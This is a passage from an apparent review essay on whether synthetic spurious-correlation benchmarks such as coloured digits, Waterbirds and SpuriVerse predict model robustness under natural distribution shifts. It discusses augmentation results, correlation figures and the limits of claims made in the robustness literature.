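| Nothing | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

AugMix combines simple image edits, and DeepAugment distorts images with a second network. Using both together lowered the error on renditions to 53.2 per cent. Neither reduced the error much on French shopfronts, and none of the methods helped much on photographs of clothing with changes in size, viewpoint and occlusion.

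The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues found that AugMix and DeepAugment together also had a substantial effective robustness of 11.2 points on the renditions, and they had not ruled out that a particular synthetic change could predict a particular natural one. Synthetic blur resembles natural blur, and edits that disrupt texture help a network recognise drawings, but neither kind of edit resembles a change of country. A synthetic test seems most likely to predict results under a natural shift that changes the same property of the image.

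Much of this evidence concerns corruptions rather than shortcuts. Noise or fog added to a test image does not correlate with its label in training, so a network cannot have learned to use it as a cue. Taori and colleagues also tested no models trained with group DRO or related methods, because they knew of none available for ImageNet. The correlation of 0.24 therefore cannot be applied to Waterbirds or Spawrious. It shows only that researchers need to check a synthetic test against natural data before using it as a substitute.

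SpuriVerse allows a small comparison specific to shortcuts, because it has original and generated images for each cue. Across the 15 models, the published scores on the original and generated images have a correlation of 0.47. Excluding GPT-4o, whose errors determined the choice of original images, raises it to 0.69, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.25 to 0.89. This is a favourable case, since both sets use the same questions and cues. Even so, some rankings change considerably. For example, o3 scored 7.4 points higher than Llama 3.2 11B on the generated images but 8.9 points lower on the original ones. Agreement between different datasets is even less certain, as the mild correlation between methods' scores on Waterbirds and CelebA showed.

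Selecting images by one model's errors, as SpuriVerse and CounterAnimal do, can also distort a ranking of models. Taori and colleagues examined ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance. Among more accurate models, each extra point of accuracy on ordinary images came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Natural images can therefore still give a misleading picture of how fast models are improving.

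### Synthetic datasets as experiments

The strongest defence of synthetic datasets is that they are controlled experiments on mechanisms, and their makers did not need them to predict results elsewhere. Nam and colleagues isolated the effect of an easier cue by swapping digit and colour, more cleanly than any collection of natural photographs could have. The two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues and the separate cues in UrbanCars also exposed failures of particular methods that would have been hard to trace in natural images.

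On this view, the simplicity of coloured digits is an advantage when studying why a method fails, and Lynch and colleagues overlook this part of the digits' purpose when they call them over-simplistic.

Results on synthetic shortcuts can support a claim that a mechanism exists or that a method can fail, but some papers use them to claim that a method works in general, which they do not establish. The title of the paper that introduced DFR, "Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations", is too broad given the later results on medical images. Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, although they found that synthetic augmentation helped little with French shopfronts and clothing.

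Other papers blur the difference between planted and natural correlations. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) sorts its datasets into synthetic, semi-synthetic and naturalistic, and places both Waterbirds and CelebA in the naturalistic category. The correlation in Waterbirds is planted, so good results in that category would partly reflect performance on a planted correlation. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) tests its method on coloured digits, Waterbirds, CelebA and Spawrious, using Spawrious to represent domain generalisation. Experimenters created the correlations in all of these except CelebA, so success on the other three is evidence about planted cues.

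Bell and colleagues used benchmarks as forecasts most explicitly when they chose a method for Dollar Street based on results on the benchmark most similar to that dataset. This kind of forecast can be checked, unlike a general claim of robustness, but the gain on Dollar Street was small and did not settle whether the approach works.
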